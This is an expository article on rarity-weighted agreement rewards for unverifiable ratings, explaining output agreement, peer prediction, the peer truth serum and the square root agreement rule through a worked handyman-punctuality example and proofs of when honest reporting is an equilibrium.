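# Rarity-weighted agreement rewards and truthful reporting across many tasks

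## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Rarity-weighted agreement rewards pay people for answers that nobody can check. A platform puts the same question to two people, pays them if their answers match, and pays more for a match on an answer that people seldom agree on. These rewards belong to a branch of game theory that Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, call information elicitation without verification. The best-developed rule of this kind is the square root agreement rule, which Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016), in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, designed for platforms that collect many similar judgements.

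Many businesses depend on such judgements. Customers rate restaurants and tradesmen, students in large online courses grade one another's essays, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, label images. A firm that sends handymen to people's homes would like to ask every customer "Did the handyman arrive on time?", partly because, as Kamble and colleagues note, a customer may blame the whole platform for one bad visit and leave. Nobody from the firm was in the house, so the firm has only the customer's answer and perhaps those of other customers the same handyman visited.

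Raters' answers may be unreliable for two reasons. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, point out that forming and reporting an opinion takes time while the benefit goes to other people, and that raters often have a motive to distort the truth because they want to be nice, fear retaliation, or have a stake in the outcome. A flat fee for each answer does not help much, because a rater who ticks the first box on every form earns the same fee as one who thinks about the answers.

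If the platform can verify even a few answers, it should pay for accuracy on those. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment schemes for unverifiable answers and still recommends comparing reports with the truth wherever it is available, because honesty is then a rater's best choice no matter what the others do. Often the truth is not available. Only the patient knows which side effects she felt in a drug trial, and nobody will observe the results of a policy the government did not adopt. In such cases the platform can only compare raters with one another, so each rater's pay depends on what the others report, and the raters are playing a game.

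### The terms of the game

A *task* is one item that raters evaluate, such as one handyman in the running example. A rater's *signal* is what she privately observes about the task, that is, her true answer. If the handyman promised to come at nine and came at ten, her signal is No. Her *report* is the answer she submits, which may differ from her signal if, for example, she types Yes out of kindness. Her *peer* is another rater of the same task, such as the handyman's next customer, whose report the platform compares with hers.

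A *strategy* is a rule that turns a signal into a report. Reporting honestly is a strategy, and so is always reporting Yes. Strategies can involve chance, as when a rater reports Yes after seeing Yes but tosses a coin after seeing No. Game theorists call a strategy uninformative when the reports do not depend on the signal, as with always reporting Yes.

Each task has a hidden type, and the *generating model* gives the probability of each type and the probability of each signal given the type. For student essays, the type might be the grade the essay really deserves, and the model would include how many essays deserve an A and how often a student grader takes an A essay for a B. Kamble and colleagues assume that different raters' signals are independent once the type is fixed, and that separate tasks are independent too. For their main results, they also assume that all raters form their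 signals in the same way. The signals of two customers of the same handyman are then related only through the handyman's type, but they are still informative about each other, since a customer who waited an hour has some reason to think that the next customer waited as well.

The remaining terms concern what players will do. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet for lunch but forgot to choose between two cafés, one better than the other. If both go to the good café, each gets a payoff of 2; if both go to the bad one, each gets 1; if they miss each other, each gets 0. Both going to the good café is an equilibrium because neither friend gains by going elsewhere alone. Both going to the bad café is an equilibrium for the same reason.

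A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is the same idea for players with private information. Each rater knows her own signal but has only probabilities for the others' signals. A set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no rater, given what her signal implies about the others, can raise her expected pay by changing her strategy while they keep theirs. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would lower her expected pay. Strictness matters here because honesty is trivially an equilibrium under a flat fee, as is every other set of strategies, since a rater's pay doesn't depend on what she reports.

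In a *symmetric profile*, every rater uses the same strategy on every task. All customers reporting honestly is one example, and all customers always reporting Yes is another. If the customers in one town were honest while those in the next always said Yes, the profile would not be symmetric. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium in a stated class, as the good café does for the two friends. The class matters because an equilibrium may pay more than every other symmetric one and still pay less than some arrangement in which raters use different strategies.

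### Two kinds of handymen

Kamble and colleagues illustrate their model with two types of handyman. A Punctual handyman gives each customer the signal Yes with probability 0.95 and No with probability 0.05, because even reliable people get stuck in traffic. A Not Punctual handyman gives Yes and No with probability 0.50 each. The calculations below also depend on how common each type is, so they add the assumption that the two are equally common.

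Take two honest customers of the same randomly chosen handyman. Given the type their signals are independent, so the chance that both say Yes is the average of the two squared probabilities:

0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.50² = 0.576

The chance that both say No is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.50² = 0.126. The chance that the first says Yes and the second says No is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.149, and the reverse order has the same probability.

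| | Peer says Yes | Peer says No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater says Yes | 0.576 | 0.149 | 0.725 |
| Rater says No | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.275 |

By Bayes' rule, a customer who saw No should be about 91% sure that her handyman is Not Punctual (0.25 divided by 0.275), because that type is much more likely to produce a No. But a Not Punctual handyman is still on time for half of his customers, and there is a 9% chance that hers is Punctual and happened to be late. The probability that her peer saw Yes is therefore 0.149/0.275, or 0.54, so she should expect the next customer to disagree with her even though she has good evidence that the handyman is unreliable.

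### Output agreement

The simplest way to pay for unverifiable answers is to pay a fixed sum whenever two people's answers match. Waggoner and Chen trace the name for this rule, output agreement, to a 2008 article by the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) describes their best-known application of it, the ESP game, in which two strangers see the same picture, cannot communicate, and score points when both type the same word. Nobody asks them to describe the picture, but it is the only thing they share, so a word that describes it is the easiest one to agree on. In four months of 2003 the game drew 13,630 players, who produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images.

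Applied to the handymen, with a payment of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, output agreement goes wrong in two ways.

One problem is that honesty is not an equilibrium. Suppose all other customers are honest. A customer who saw No matches her peer with probability 0.46 if she reports No and 0.54 if she reports Yes, so she earns more on average by lying. If she always reports Yes, her average pay per task rises from 0.70 to 0.725. The gain is small, but each lie replaces a No with a Yes, and the firm most needs the No reports because they indicate lateness. Waggoner and Chen give the example of a player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the partner may not know the species. They prove that output agreement elicits what the players know in common rather than what each knows privately. Lehmann, less formally, regards such schemes as in effect guessing games that pay whoever guesses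 the majority's opinion.

This failure depends on the numbers in the example. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) state in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that, with two possible answers, honesty is an equilibrium if, after each signal, a rater thinks her peer more likely saw the same thing than the opposite. In the handyman example, this condition fails when the rater sees No. If Not Punctual handymen were on time for 40% of their customers instead of 50%, a rater who saw No would think there was a 0.56 probability that her peer also saw No, and honest reporting would become an equilibrium.

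Even that equilibrium may not be robust. Frongillo and colleagues consider raters who observe something finer than Yes or No. In their example, each grader's impression of an essay is a number, the essay's quality plus personal noise, on a scale where the average is 0. The teacher asks graders to report "high" whenever that number exceeds 0.1. If we consider only the two categories, the condition for honesty holds comfortably. But a grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks a peer's impression has only a 0.48 chance of exceeding 0.1, so she reports "low". Once graders just above the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises, and graders just above the new one have the same incentive to report "low". This continues until everyone reports "low" regardless of the essay. The only finite threshold that gives an equilibrium in this example is exactly 0, and any small error there starts the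 same kind of drift.

The other failure occurs whatever the numbers are. If every customer always reports Yes, every comparison produces a match and everyone earns 1, the most that the rule can pay. No customer gains by deviating, since a lone No would match nothing and earn 0. If everyone reports honestly, two reports match with probability 0.576 + 0.126, or 0.70. Making the late handymen later does not fix this. In the variant with 40%, honesty is an equilibrium but pays 0.71, while "always Yes" and "always No" each pay 1. Raters who coordinate on a single answer earn the maximum without having to form an opinion, and the firm learns nothing about its handymen.

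Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a large group of players might agree, on some popular website, to type "a" for every image. Most of their defences were aimed at preventing or detecting such collusion. They paired players at random, watched for sudden drops in the time that pairs needed to agree, and, if a conspiracy did appear, could replace live partners with recordings of earlier honest games. Another defence was closer to rewarding rarity. Once players had agreed on a word for an image, it became a taboo word that later players of the same image could not use, so after "man" or "picture" had been ruled out, they had to find something more specific. A taboo in effect reduces the reward for a popular match to zero, which works for pictures with dozens of possible labels but is useless for a question with two answers.

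### Peer prediction

A different line of work tried to repair the incentives by changing what raters are paid for. In the peer-prediction method, which Miller and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2005, a rater still submits only her signal. The organiser (the "center") then uses her report to forecast another rater's report, and pays her according to how accurate that forecast is.

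Their example has two equally common kinds of products. The better kind gives a user the signal "high" with probability 0.85, the worse kind with probability 0.45. A user who saw "low" should still expect the next user to see "high" with probability 0.54, so under output agreement she would lie, as in the handymen example. Under peer prediction, her report of "low" leads the center to forecast "high" with probability 0.54, which is exactly what she believes. If she had reported "high", the center would have forecast "high" with probability 0.71.

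The center pays by a proper scoring rule, under which a person's expected score is highest when the forecast matches her beliefs. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Using this rule, Miller and colleagues calculate an expected score of −0.69 for the honest report and −0.75 for the lie. The scores are negative, but adding a constant to all of them does not change the incentives. Honesty is now a strict equilibrium, although the honest rater still expects her peer to disagree with her.

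This works only if the center knows the generating model, which it needs to compute the forecasts, and the raters hold the same beliefs about that model. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. That is reasonable for a restaurant guide with a long history but harder for a new kind of research grant, where each reviewer may have her own view of what a typical proposal looks like. A rater who thinks the center's figures are wrong may misreport to push the forecast closer to what she believes.

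The method also leaves raters with a reason to coordinate. In the same example, if all raters always report "high", the center always forecasts "high" with probability 0.71, and the peer's report is always "high". Each rater then scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments. They reply that the center can make the payments sum to zero, so that the raters cannot gain as a group, and can choose each rater's peer at random after the reports are in.

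Jurca and Faltings show the same difficulty in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, using a scheme that looks much more like output agreement. A homeowner rates a plumber and earns money only if her report matches another client's. A match on a positive report earns $1.54, and a match on a negative one earns $2.62 because bad service is less common. If other clients report honestly, each client does best by being honest too. For example, a dissatisfied client believes that the next client will be satisfied with probability 0.39, so she expects to earn 0.61 × $2.62, or $1.60, from an honest negative report and only $0.60 from a false positive one. But clients can earn more by all giving the same report regardless of the service. Everyone reporting "positive" and everyone reporting "negative" are both equilibria, and they guarantee each client $1.54 and $2.62 respectively,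 compared with an average of about $1.40 when everyone is honest.

According to Jurca and Faltings, every such scheme for yes-or-no answers that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a lying equilibrium that pays more. They propose comparing each report with several others instead of one, and show that payments can then make honesty the only symmetric equilibrium. But the designer still has to calculate those payments from the same probabilities that the center needed in peer prediction.

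The plumber's prices are fixed in advance, so they reward a conspiracy well. A negative match still pays $2.62 even when every client in town reports negative. Kamble and colleagues keep the form of output agreement, which raters can easily understand, but pay less for a match on an answer when agreement on that answer is more common across the platform's other tasks. A platform with thousands of handymen can measure how common agreement on each answer is from the reports themselves, without knowing the generating model. The question is whether it can set prices that make honesty both a stable outcome and the best-paid one.

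## How the square root rule sets the reward, and why honesty is the best reply

In *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms*, Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2023) set the reward for a match by dividing a fixed amount by the answer's "popularity index". This index is the square root of how often two raters of the same task agree on that answer.

### Setting the prices

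Suppose a platform has 1,002 handymen, and a customer called Ann has rated two of them. To pay her, the platform goes through these steps:

1. Set aside the two handymen Ann rated.
2. For each of the other 1,000, pick any two of his customers and compare their reports.
3. For each answer, find the fraction of the 1,000 pairs in which both customers gave it.
4. Take the square root of that fraction. This is the answer's popularity index.
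5. Divide a constant K by the index. This is the price of a match on that answer.
6. For each handyman Ann did rate, choose another of his customers as her peer. If the two reports match, pay Ann the price of the answer they share. If they differ, pay her nothing for that handyman.

If all the customers are honest and the pairs exactly match the probabilities in the handyman example, 576 pairs agree on Yes, 126 agree on No and 298 disagree. With K = 1, the rewards are as follows.

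| Answer | Pairs that agree on it | Frequency | Popularity index | Price of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 576 | 0.576 | 0.759 | 1.32 |
| No | 126 | 0.126 | 0.355 | 2.82 |

Real counts would scatter around these figures, but less so as the number of tasks grows. The platform counts agreements between pairs here rather than individual reports. Customers say No in 27.5% of reports, so if two customers' reports on the same handyman were statistically independent, both would say No in only 7.6% of pairs. The actual figure is 12.6% because a handyman who is often late tends to disappoint both customers.

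The platform leaves Ann's own handymen out of the count when it sets her prices. If her reports counted, each No she submitted could make agreement on No look more common and lower the price she would earn for it. The platform also leaves out other customers' reports on those handymen, because Ann's signal is informative about what those customers saw. If she waited an hour, they probably did too, and their agreement on No would lower the price of No just when she has a No to report. With a thousand tasks these effects would be tiny, but leaving the tasks out removes them completely. Since separate tasks are independent, Ann's prices don't depend on what she sees or reports, and her expected reward for a report is its price multiplied by her chance of a match.

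Step 5 fails if no pair agreed on an answer, because the platform would have to divide by zero. Kamble and colleagues set the price at zero in that case, so a match on an answer that no pair shares elsewhere earns nothing. Without such a convention, a match on that answer would earn an unlimited reward. Prices can still be high, since a single agreement among 1,000 pairs gives a price of about 32 when K = 1. But honest raters will seldom face the zero price on a large platform. If each customer gives a particular answer 5% of the time, pairs agree on it at least 0.25% of the time, so the chance that none of 1,000 pairs agrees on it is at most about 8%, and with 10,000 pairs it is negligible.

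### Two customers work out what to report

Suppose everyone else is honest and Ann's handyman came late. She thinks her peer saw No with probability 0.459 and Yes with probability 0.541. Her expected reward is 0.459 × 2.82, or 1.29, if she reports No, and 0.541 × 1.32, or 0.71, if she reports Yes. Yes is still more likely to match, as it was under output agreement, but the reward for matching on No is more than twice as large.

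A customer whose handyman came on time also does better by telling the truth, even though the reward for agreeing on No is higher. She expects 0.795 × 1.32, or 1.05, from an honest Yes, but only 0.205 × 2.82, or 0.58, from a false No, because a peer is unlikely to agree with her lie.

*Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives an intuition for this. Paying for matches encourages a rater to report her own signal, and dividing the payment by the popularity index removes the incentive to give an answer only because it is popular.

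### The proof

The rewards in the example might have worked by luck, so we need to check that the square root rule works for any generating model. Let P(y) be the probability that a rater's signal is y, and P(y, z) the probability that, of two raters of the same task, the first sees y and the second sees z. P(y, y) is therefore the probability that both see y. We assume that there are enough tasks for the platform's frequencies to equal these probabilities, and that everyone except Ann is honest.

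If Ann sees y, her peer also saw y with probability P(y, y)/P(y). A match on y pays K/√P(y, y). Her expected reward for the truth is therefore

K × P(y, y) / [P(y) × √P(y, y)] = K × √P(y, y) / P(y)

If she reports some other answer z, she matches her peer with probability P(y, z)/P(y), and a match pays K/√P(z, z). Her expected reward for the lie is

K × P(y, z) / [P(y) × √P(z, z)]

Both expressions contain K and P(y), which cancel when we compare them. Multiplying what is left by √P(z, z), we find that the truth pays at least as much as the lie whenever

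√P(y, y) × √P(z, z) ≥ P(y, z)

In the handyman example, the left side is 0.759 × 0.355, or 0.270, and the right side is 0.149. The condition is symmetric in y and z, so the same inequality deters a customer who saw No from reporting Yes and a customer who saw Yes from reporting No.

It always holds because signals are independent once the type is fixed. For each type, the chance that one sees y and the other sees z is therefore the chance of y times the chance of z. P(y, z) is the average of these products over the types, weighted by how common each type is.

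Kamble and colleagues rewrite this average using vectors, which for present purposes are just lists of numbers. The vector v(y) has one entry for each type, equal to the square root of the type's probability times the chance that a rater sees y when the task is of that type. With Punctual handymen first and Not Punctual ones second, the example gives

v(Yes) = (0.672, 0.354)

v(No) = (0.035, 0.354)

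If we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results, we get 0.672 × 0.035 + 0.354 × 0.354 = 0.149, which is P(Yes, No). This sum is the dot product of the two vectors. The dot product of v(No) with itself is P(No, No), and its square root is the length of v(No). So the popularity index of an answer is the length of its vector, and to prove the inequality we need to show that the dot product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths.

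This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. To prove it, we divide each vector by its length to get two vectors, a and b, of length 1. The sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries cannot be negative. When we expand the squares, this sum equals 1 + 1 minus twice the dot product of a and b, so the dot product is at most 1. Multiplying by the two original lengths gives the result.

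Ann can't do better by randomising. If she tosses a coin to choose between two reports, her expected reward is the average of their expected rewards, which is at most the larger of the two. She also can't gain by coordinating her reports on her two handymen, because her report on one affects neither her prices nor her chance of a match on the other. Honesty is therefore a best reply when everyone else is honest, so everyone reporting honestly is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

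The proof doesn't depend on particular values of the probabilities, so nobody has to know them. Lehmann lists common priors (shared beliefs about the probabilities) among the rule's requirements, but Kamble and colleagues require less. A customer who thinks nine in ten handymen are punctual and one who thinks three in ten are will expect different rewards, yet both expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. This is an advantage over peer prediction, but it depends on the platform calculating rewards from the same batch of reports, so that each rater expects rewards in line with her own beliefs. If the platform instead announced last month's rewards in advance, a rater who thought the reward for No was too high for this month's handymen might have a reason to report No falsely.

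The assumption that raters are identical matters more. P(y, y) is the squared length of a vector only because both raters have the same chances of seeing y. If Ann's peer judged lateness differently from Ann, P(y, y) would be the dot product of two different vectors, and Cauchy-Schwarz would no longer guarantee that truthful reporting earns the highest reward.

### How much a lie costs

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. When we substitute this into the formula for the lie, the length of v(z) cancels, and the expected reward for lying is the honest reward multiplied by the cosine of the angle between v(y) and v(z). The vectors for Yes and No are 57 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.55. A customer who lies therefore expects 55% of the reward she would expect for telling the truth, whichever answer she saw.

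The angle depends on how different the two answers are as evidence about the handyman's type. Yes is nearly twice as likely for a Punctual handyman as for a Not Punctual one, while No is ten times as likely for a Not Punctual one, so their vectors point in clearly different directions. If the two answers were almost the same evidence, their vectors would point in almost the same direction and lying would barely lower the expected reward.

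Kamble and colleagues measure the safety margin by a gap, δ (delta). Each pair of answers has a difference, which is the product of the two lengths minus the dot product, and δ is the smallest of these differences. The handyman example has only one pair of answers, so δ is 0.270 − 0.149, or 0.121. If Ann reports z whenever she sees y, her average loss per task, counting the tasks where she sees something else, is K times the difference for that pair, divided by the popularity index of z. The index is never more than 1, so the loss is at least K times δ. If she reports Yes whenever she sees No, she loses 0.121/0.759, or 0.16 per handyman.

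That policy is the same as always reporting Yes, so Ann also loses 0.16 if she ticks Yes without thinking while everyone else is honest, averaging 0.95 per handyman instead of 1.11. A customer who has already waited at her door can form an opinion without any work, but a student who grades essays has to read them. If the student's margin were also 0.16 and reading an essay took effort she valued at 10 cents, K would have to be more than about 63 cents to make honest grading worthwhile. Kamble and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough tasks and m possible answers, an honest rater among honest raters expects to beat any uninformative strategy by at least K × δ × (m − 1), less an amount that can be made as small as one likes.

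Honesty is a strict equilibrium when δ is greater than zero, which is true in all but two cases. In the first, some answer never occurs, and the platform can delete it. In the second, the probabilities of two answers are proportional across the types, so that one is, for example, four times as likely as the other whatever the type.

The second case could arise if the firm split No into "No, and it was raining" and "No, and it was dry". Suppose one visit in five takes place in the rain, whoever the handyman is, and his customers book different days, so one customer's weather doesn't help predict another's. The two new answers then carry the same information about the handyman. A customer who waited in the rain would expect the same reward for either answer, so she would have no incentive to report the weather truthfully. Kamble and colleagues suggest merging such answers, which loses no information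 about the handyman's type. Their requirement is no stricter than that of Miller and colleagues, who need different signals to lead a rater to different forecasts of her peer's report.

Near-duplicate answers cause a milder version of the same problem. If the platform asks for the probability of some event and one rater says 8% while her peer says 9%, they earn nothing although they almost agree. Lehmann considers this an obvious downside of the rule, since a match with a random peer becomes unlikely when there are many similar answers. Honesty is still the best reply in theory, but payments become rare and large, and a rater who believes 8% loses almost nothing on average by reporting 9%.

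The platform could offer a few broad categories instead. But if two merged answers carried different information, raters would have more signals than possible reports, as the graders did in Frongillo and colleagues' essay example. The proof above doesn't cover that case because it assumes that every signal has its own report.

### Why the square root

The rain example also shows why the reward uses a square root. Customers whose handyman is late have dry weather four times as often as rain, so a rater who reports "dry" is four times as likely to match her peer as one who reports "rain". Pairs agree on "dry" sixteen times as often as on "rain", because both raters must give the same answer. Since the weather is irrelevant to the handyman, the platform wants neither answer to have an advantage. It must therefore make the reward for agreeing on "rain" four times the reward for agreeing on "dry",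 which is the square root of the sixteen-to-one ratio between the two kinds of agreement.

If the platform divided by the agreement frequency itself, "rain" would pay sixteen times as much as "dry" with a quarter of the chance of a match, and every customer with a late handyman would claim it had rained. If it paid a flat sum, they would all say it had been dry. The square root makes them indifferent between two answers that carry the same information, so any difference in information makes the truthful answer the better choice.

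The ordinary handyman example shows the same overcorrection. Without the square root, a match on Yes would pay 1.74 and a match on No would pay 7.94. A customer whose handyman came on time would then expect 1.38 from an honest Yes and 1.63 from a false No, so she would earn more by reporting that he was late.

The platform could also divide by the agreement frequency raised to a power other than one half. A power of zero gives output agreement, and a power of one gives the overcorrection just described. In the handyman example, honesty is a best reply for any power between about 0.11 and 0.89. This range narrows as the answers become more similar in the information they carry. For answers like "rain" and "dry", which differ in popularity but hardly at all in information, it shrinks toward one half, which is the only power that works for every generating model.

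### Dividing by how often raters give an answer

A simpler way to reward rarity is to divide by how often raters give an answer overall. This is the inverse-frequency rule, and its best-known form is the peer truth serum, which Jurca and Faltings introduced in 2011. A rater who matches her peer on an answer earns 1 divided by that answer's share of all reports. A match on an answer that accounts for half of all reports earns 2, and a match on one that accounts for a tenth earns 10.

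The original peer truth serum took these shares from a distribution that everyone already knew. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) point out in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* that raters could then collude on the least likely answer and collect its high reward every time. Their version calculates the shares from the reports on all tasks, leaving out only the report of the rater being rewarded. It also subtracts 1 from every reward, so that a rater who answers at random has an expected reward of zero, and multiplies the result by a constant to compensate raters for their effort. Neither adjustment changes which report earns the most.

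Their example has ten tasks, four possible answers and 40 reports, of which 20 are a, 12 are b, 4 are c and 4 are d. A new worker solves one of the tasks and gets the answer a. She thinks her peer will report a with probability 0.75, b or c with probability 0.10 each, and d with probability 0.05. Her expected score for an answer is the probability that her peer reports it, divided by its share of the 40 reports, minus 1. Reporting a therefore gives her 0.75/0.5 − 1, or 0.5, while b would give −0.67, c would give 0 and d would give −0.5. If she had not looked at the task, every answer would give 0, because her chance of a match would equal the answer's share.

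By the same cancellation, an informed rater's expected reward for a report is the probability that her peer gives that answer on this task, divided by the answer's share across all tasks. She therefore expects to earn the most by reporting the answer whose probability her own signal raised by the largest factor. Honesty is her best reply only if that is always the answer she saw, which Radanovic and colleagues call the self-predicting condition.

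With two answers, the condition is easy to meet. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) note in *Peer Truth Serum* that it holds whenever seeing an answer makes a rater think it more likely that her peer saw it too. The handymen satisfy it, since seeing No raises the probability of No from 0.275 to 0.459 and lowers that of Yes. With more than two answers, it still holds if seeing an answer makes only that answer more likely. It can also hold when answers are somewhat correlated. For example, someone who measures a temperature of 26 degrees may think readings of 25 and 27 have become more likely too, as long as the probability of 26 has risen by the largest proportion.

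### Where the inverse-frequency rule fails

The condition can fail when a rare answer is stronger evidence of a type than a common one. Suppose the firm asks whether the handyman came on time, early or late, and has two equally common types of handymen. Keen handymen come on time with probability 0.5, early with 0.3 and late with 0.2. Careless ones come on time with probability 0.3, late with 0.7 and never early.

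A customer whose handyman came on time should be 62.5% sure that he is Keen. That makes an on-time arrival for her peer slightly more likely than usual and an early arrival much more likely, because only Keen handymen come early. If the other customers are honest, her expected rewards are as follows.

| Her report | Chance that her peer gives it | Share of all reports | Reward under inverse frequency | Reward under the square root rule |
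|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.4250 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Early | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Late | 0.3875 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Under the inverse-frequency rule, she does best by reporting that the handyman came early, although he did not. Her signal raised the probability of "early" by 25% but that of "on time" by only about 6%.

The square root rule avoids this because the frequency of agreement depends on how closely an answer is tied to a type. Only Keen handymen arrive early, so two customers of the same handyman both report "early" in 4.5% of pairs, twice the 2.25% we would expect if their reports were unrelated. They both report "on time" in 17% of pairs, barely above the 16% we would expect from unrelated reports. The square root rule therefore pays about 1.9 times as much for a match on "early" as for a match on "on time", compared with 2.7 times under the inverse-frequency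 rule.

Output agreement doesn't work in this example either. A customer whose handyman came on time would be honest, since "on time" is the report most likely to match. But a customer whose handyman came early knows that he is Keen and that Keen handymen are on time more often than they are early, so she would also report "on time". Under the square root rule, she expects a reward of 1.41 for truthfully reporting "early" and 1.21 for reporting "on time".

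Questions with graded answers could easily produce this pattern. If only the best kitchens ever produce an excellent meal, having a good meal may raise a diner's probability of "excellent" by a larger factor than that of "good".

### What the inverse-frequency rule gains

In return, the inverse-frequency rule requires weaker assumptions about the raters. In the version by Radanovic and colleagues, workers may differ in their beliefs, before and after solving a task, about what others report, and in how they arrive at their own answers. A worker may, for example, think she is more accurate than the rest. As long as her beliefs satisfy the self-predicting condition, honesty is her best reply to honest peers.

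A customer in the original two-answer example might be unsure that she wrote down the right appointment time. Her handyman seemed late, but this raises her probability that the next customer will say No only from 0.275 to 0.30. Under the inverse-frequency rule, she expects a reward of 0.30/0.275, or 1.09, for reporting No and 0.70/0.725, or 0.97, for reporting Yes, so she reports No honestly. Under the square root rule, she expects 0.85 for No and 0.92 for Yes, so she does better by lying. The proof that honesty is the best reply doesn't cover her case, because it assumes that every customer's signal is equally good evidence, and she thinks hers is worse than most.

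Faltings and colleagues show that essentially no other rule accommodates such people. If a rule is to make a rater honest whatever she saw, even when her signal has hardly changed her beliefs, then someone whose beliefs have not changed at all must expect the same pay for every answer. Otherwise the barely informed rater would still prefer whichever answer paid the uninformed person best. For a rule that pays for matches, an answer's price times its share of reports must therefore be the same for every answer, so the price must be a constant divided by the share. The square root rule does not meet this condition. When the others are honest, a customer who reports without looking expects 0.95 for Yes and 0.77 for No, and a doubtful customer has some of the same incentive to say Yes.

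Faltings and colleagues also consider the case where the platform's shares are somewhat wrong, as they will be when it has collected few reports. For the handymen, their formula guarantees honest reporting if each published share is within about 19% of the probability the customers assign to that answer. With larger errors, raters may misreport, but in the equilibria the paper studies, they do so only in favour of answers they believe the published shares understate. If they are right, their false reports move the published shares towards the true distribution.

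Which rule to use depends on which assumption fits the question. Kamble and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that raters are identical for factual questions about personal experience, such as whether the handyman arrived on time. That assumption is much less plausible for a question such as whether the customer liked him.

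## Why honesty out-pays every other strategy that all raters share

Honesty is an equilibrium under the square root rule, but there are others. If every customer always reports Yes, a customer who reports No never matches her peer, so she does best by saying Yes too. If every customer ignores the visit and tosses a coin, each answer has the same chance of a match and the same price, so nobody gains by changing her report. Output agreement also has these equilibria, and under it "always Yes" pays more than honesty. Kamble and colleagues claim that the square root rule reverses this ranking. They say that with many tasks, honesty pays more than the other equilibria in large classes that could naturally arise, which makes raters more likely to adopt it.

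The argument is simplest for symmetric profiles, in which all raters use the same strategy on every task. This comparison excludes arrangements in which raters change strategy from task to task, some of which earn higher rewards than honesty. We again assume there are enough tasks for the platform's frequencies to equal the true probabilities.

### What a shared strategy pays

Suppose every customer whose handyman came on time reports Yes, and half of those whose handyman came late also report Yes out of kindness. A Punctual handyman then gets a Yes from 97.5% of his customers and a Not Punctual one from 75%. The platform sees only the reports, which are the same as it would get from honest customers if its handymen were late half as often. In general, raters who all distort their signals in the same way produce the same reports as honest raters with different signals, so we can calculate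 their pay as if they were honest.

Let A(z) be the probability that two raters of the same task both report z. The price of a match on z is K/√A(z), and a rater earns this price in a fraction A(z) of her comparisons. Matches on z therefore add

A(z) × K/√A(z) = K × √A(z)

to her average pay per task. If we add up all the answers, her expected pay per task is K times the sum of √A(z). Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, call this sum the agreement measure. It is also the sum of the popularity indices. For honest customers of the handymen, it is 0.759 + 0.355, or 1.114.

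The table gives the results for several shared strategies with K = 1.

| What all customers do | Pairs agreeing on Yes | Price of Yes | Pairs agreeing on No | Price of No | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 57.6% | 1.32 | 12.6% | 2.82 | 1.114 |
| Report half of all No signals as Yes | 75.7% | 1.15 | 3.2% | 5.63 | 1.047 |
| Always report Yes | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 25% | 2.00 | 25% | 2.00 | 1 |
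| Swap Yes and No | 12.6% | 2.82 | 57.6% | 1.32 | 1.114 |

The kind customers match in 79% of comparisons, compared with 70% for honest ones, so output agreement would pay them more, but the square root rule pays them less. Their matches on Yes earn 0.87 per handyman instead of 0.76, but their matches on No earn only 0.18 instead of 0.36. The reward for each match on No doubles, but these matches happen only a quarter as often because both customers have to resist the temptation to be kind.

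This comparison holds whether or not the alternative is an equilibrium, and the kind customers' strategy is not one. If Ann's handyman was late and the other customers are kind, her peer reports No with probability 0.23. She expects 0.23 × 5.63 = 1.29 from an honest No and 0.77 × 1.15 = 0.89 from a kind Yes, so she and every other customer in her position would rather be honest.

"Always No" also pays 1, for the same reason as "always Yes". Under the square root rule, an answer that everyone gives every time pays K, however rare it would be among honest raters. Jurca and Faltings' plumber scheme, by contrast, paid most when raters conspired to give the rarer answer.

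### The smallest and largest values

The agreement measure, which is the sum of √A(z) over all answers z, is never below 1. A(z) is the probability that two raters both report z. It equals the average of the squared probabilities that a rater reports z on each type of task, weighted by how common each type is. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so √A(z) is at least the overall probability of reporting z. These overall probabilities add up to 1, so the measure is at least 1.

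The average pay from a shared strategy equals 1 only if every type produces each report with the same probability, so that one rater's report gives no information about another's. Every uninformative shared strategy meets this condition. For example, if customers say Yes at random 90% of the time, 81% of pairs agree on Yes and earn 1.11, while 1% agree on No and earn 10. Their average pay is 0.9 + 0.1, or 1. Any other random mix of answers would earn the same.

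Honest customers earn more because seeing the same handyman makes them agree more often than they would by chance. The popularity index of "Yes" exceeds its share of reports by 0.034 (0.759 against 0.725), and the index of "No" exceeds its share by 0.080 (0.355 against 0.275). These differences add up to the extra 0.114. Most of it comes from "No" because that answer is much stronger evidence about the handyman, even though customers give it much less often.

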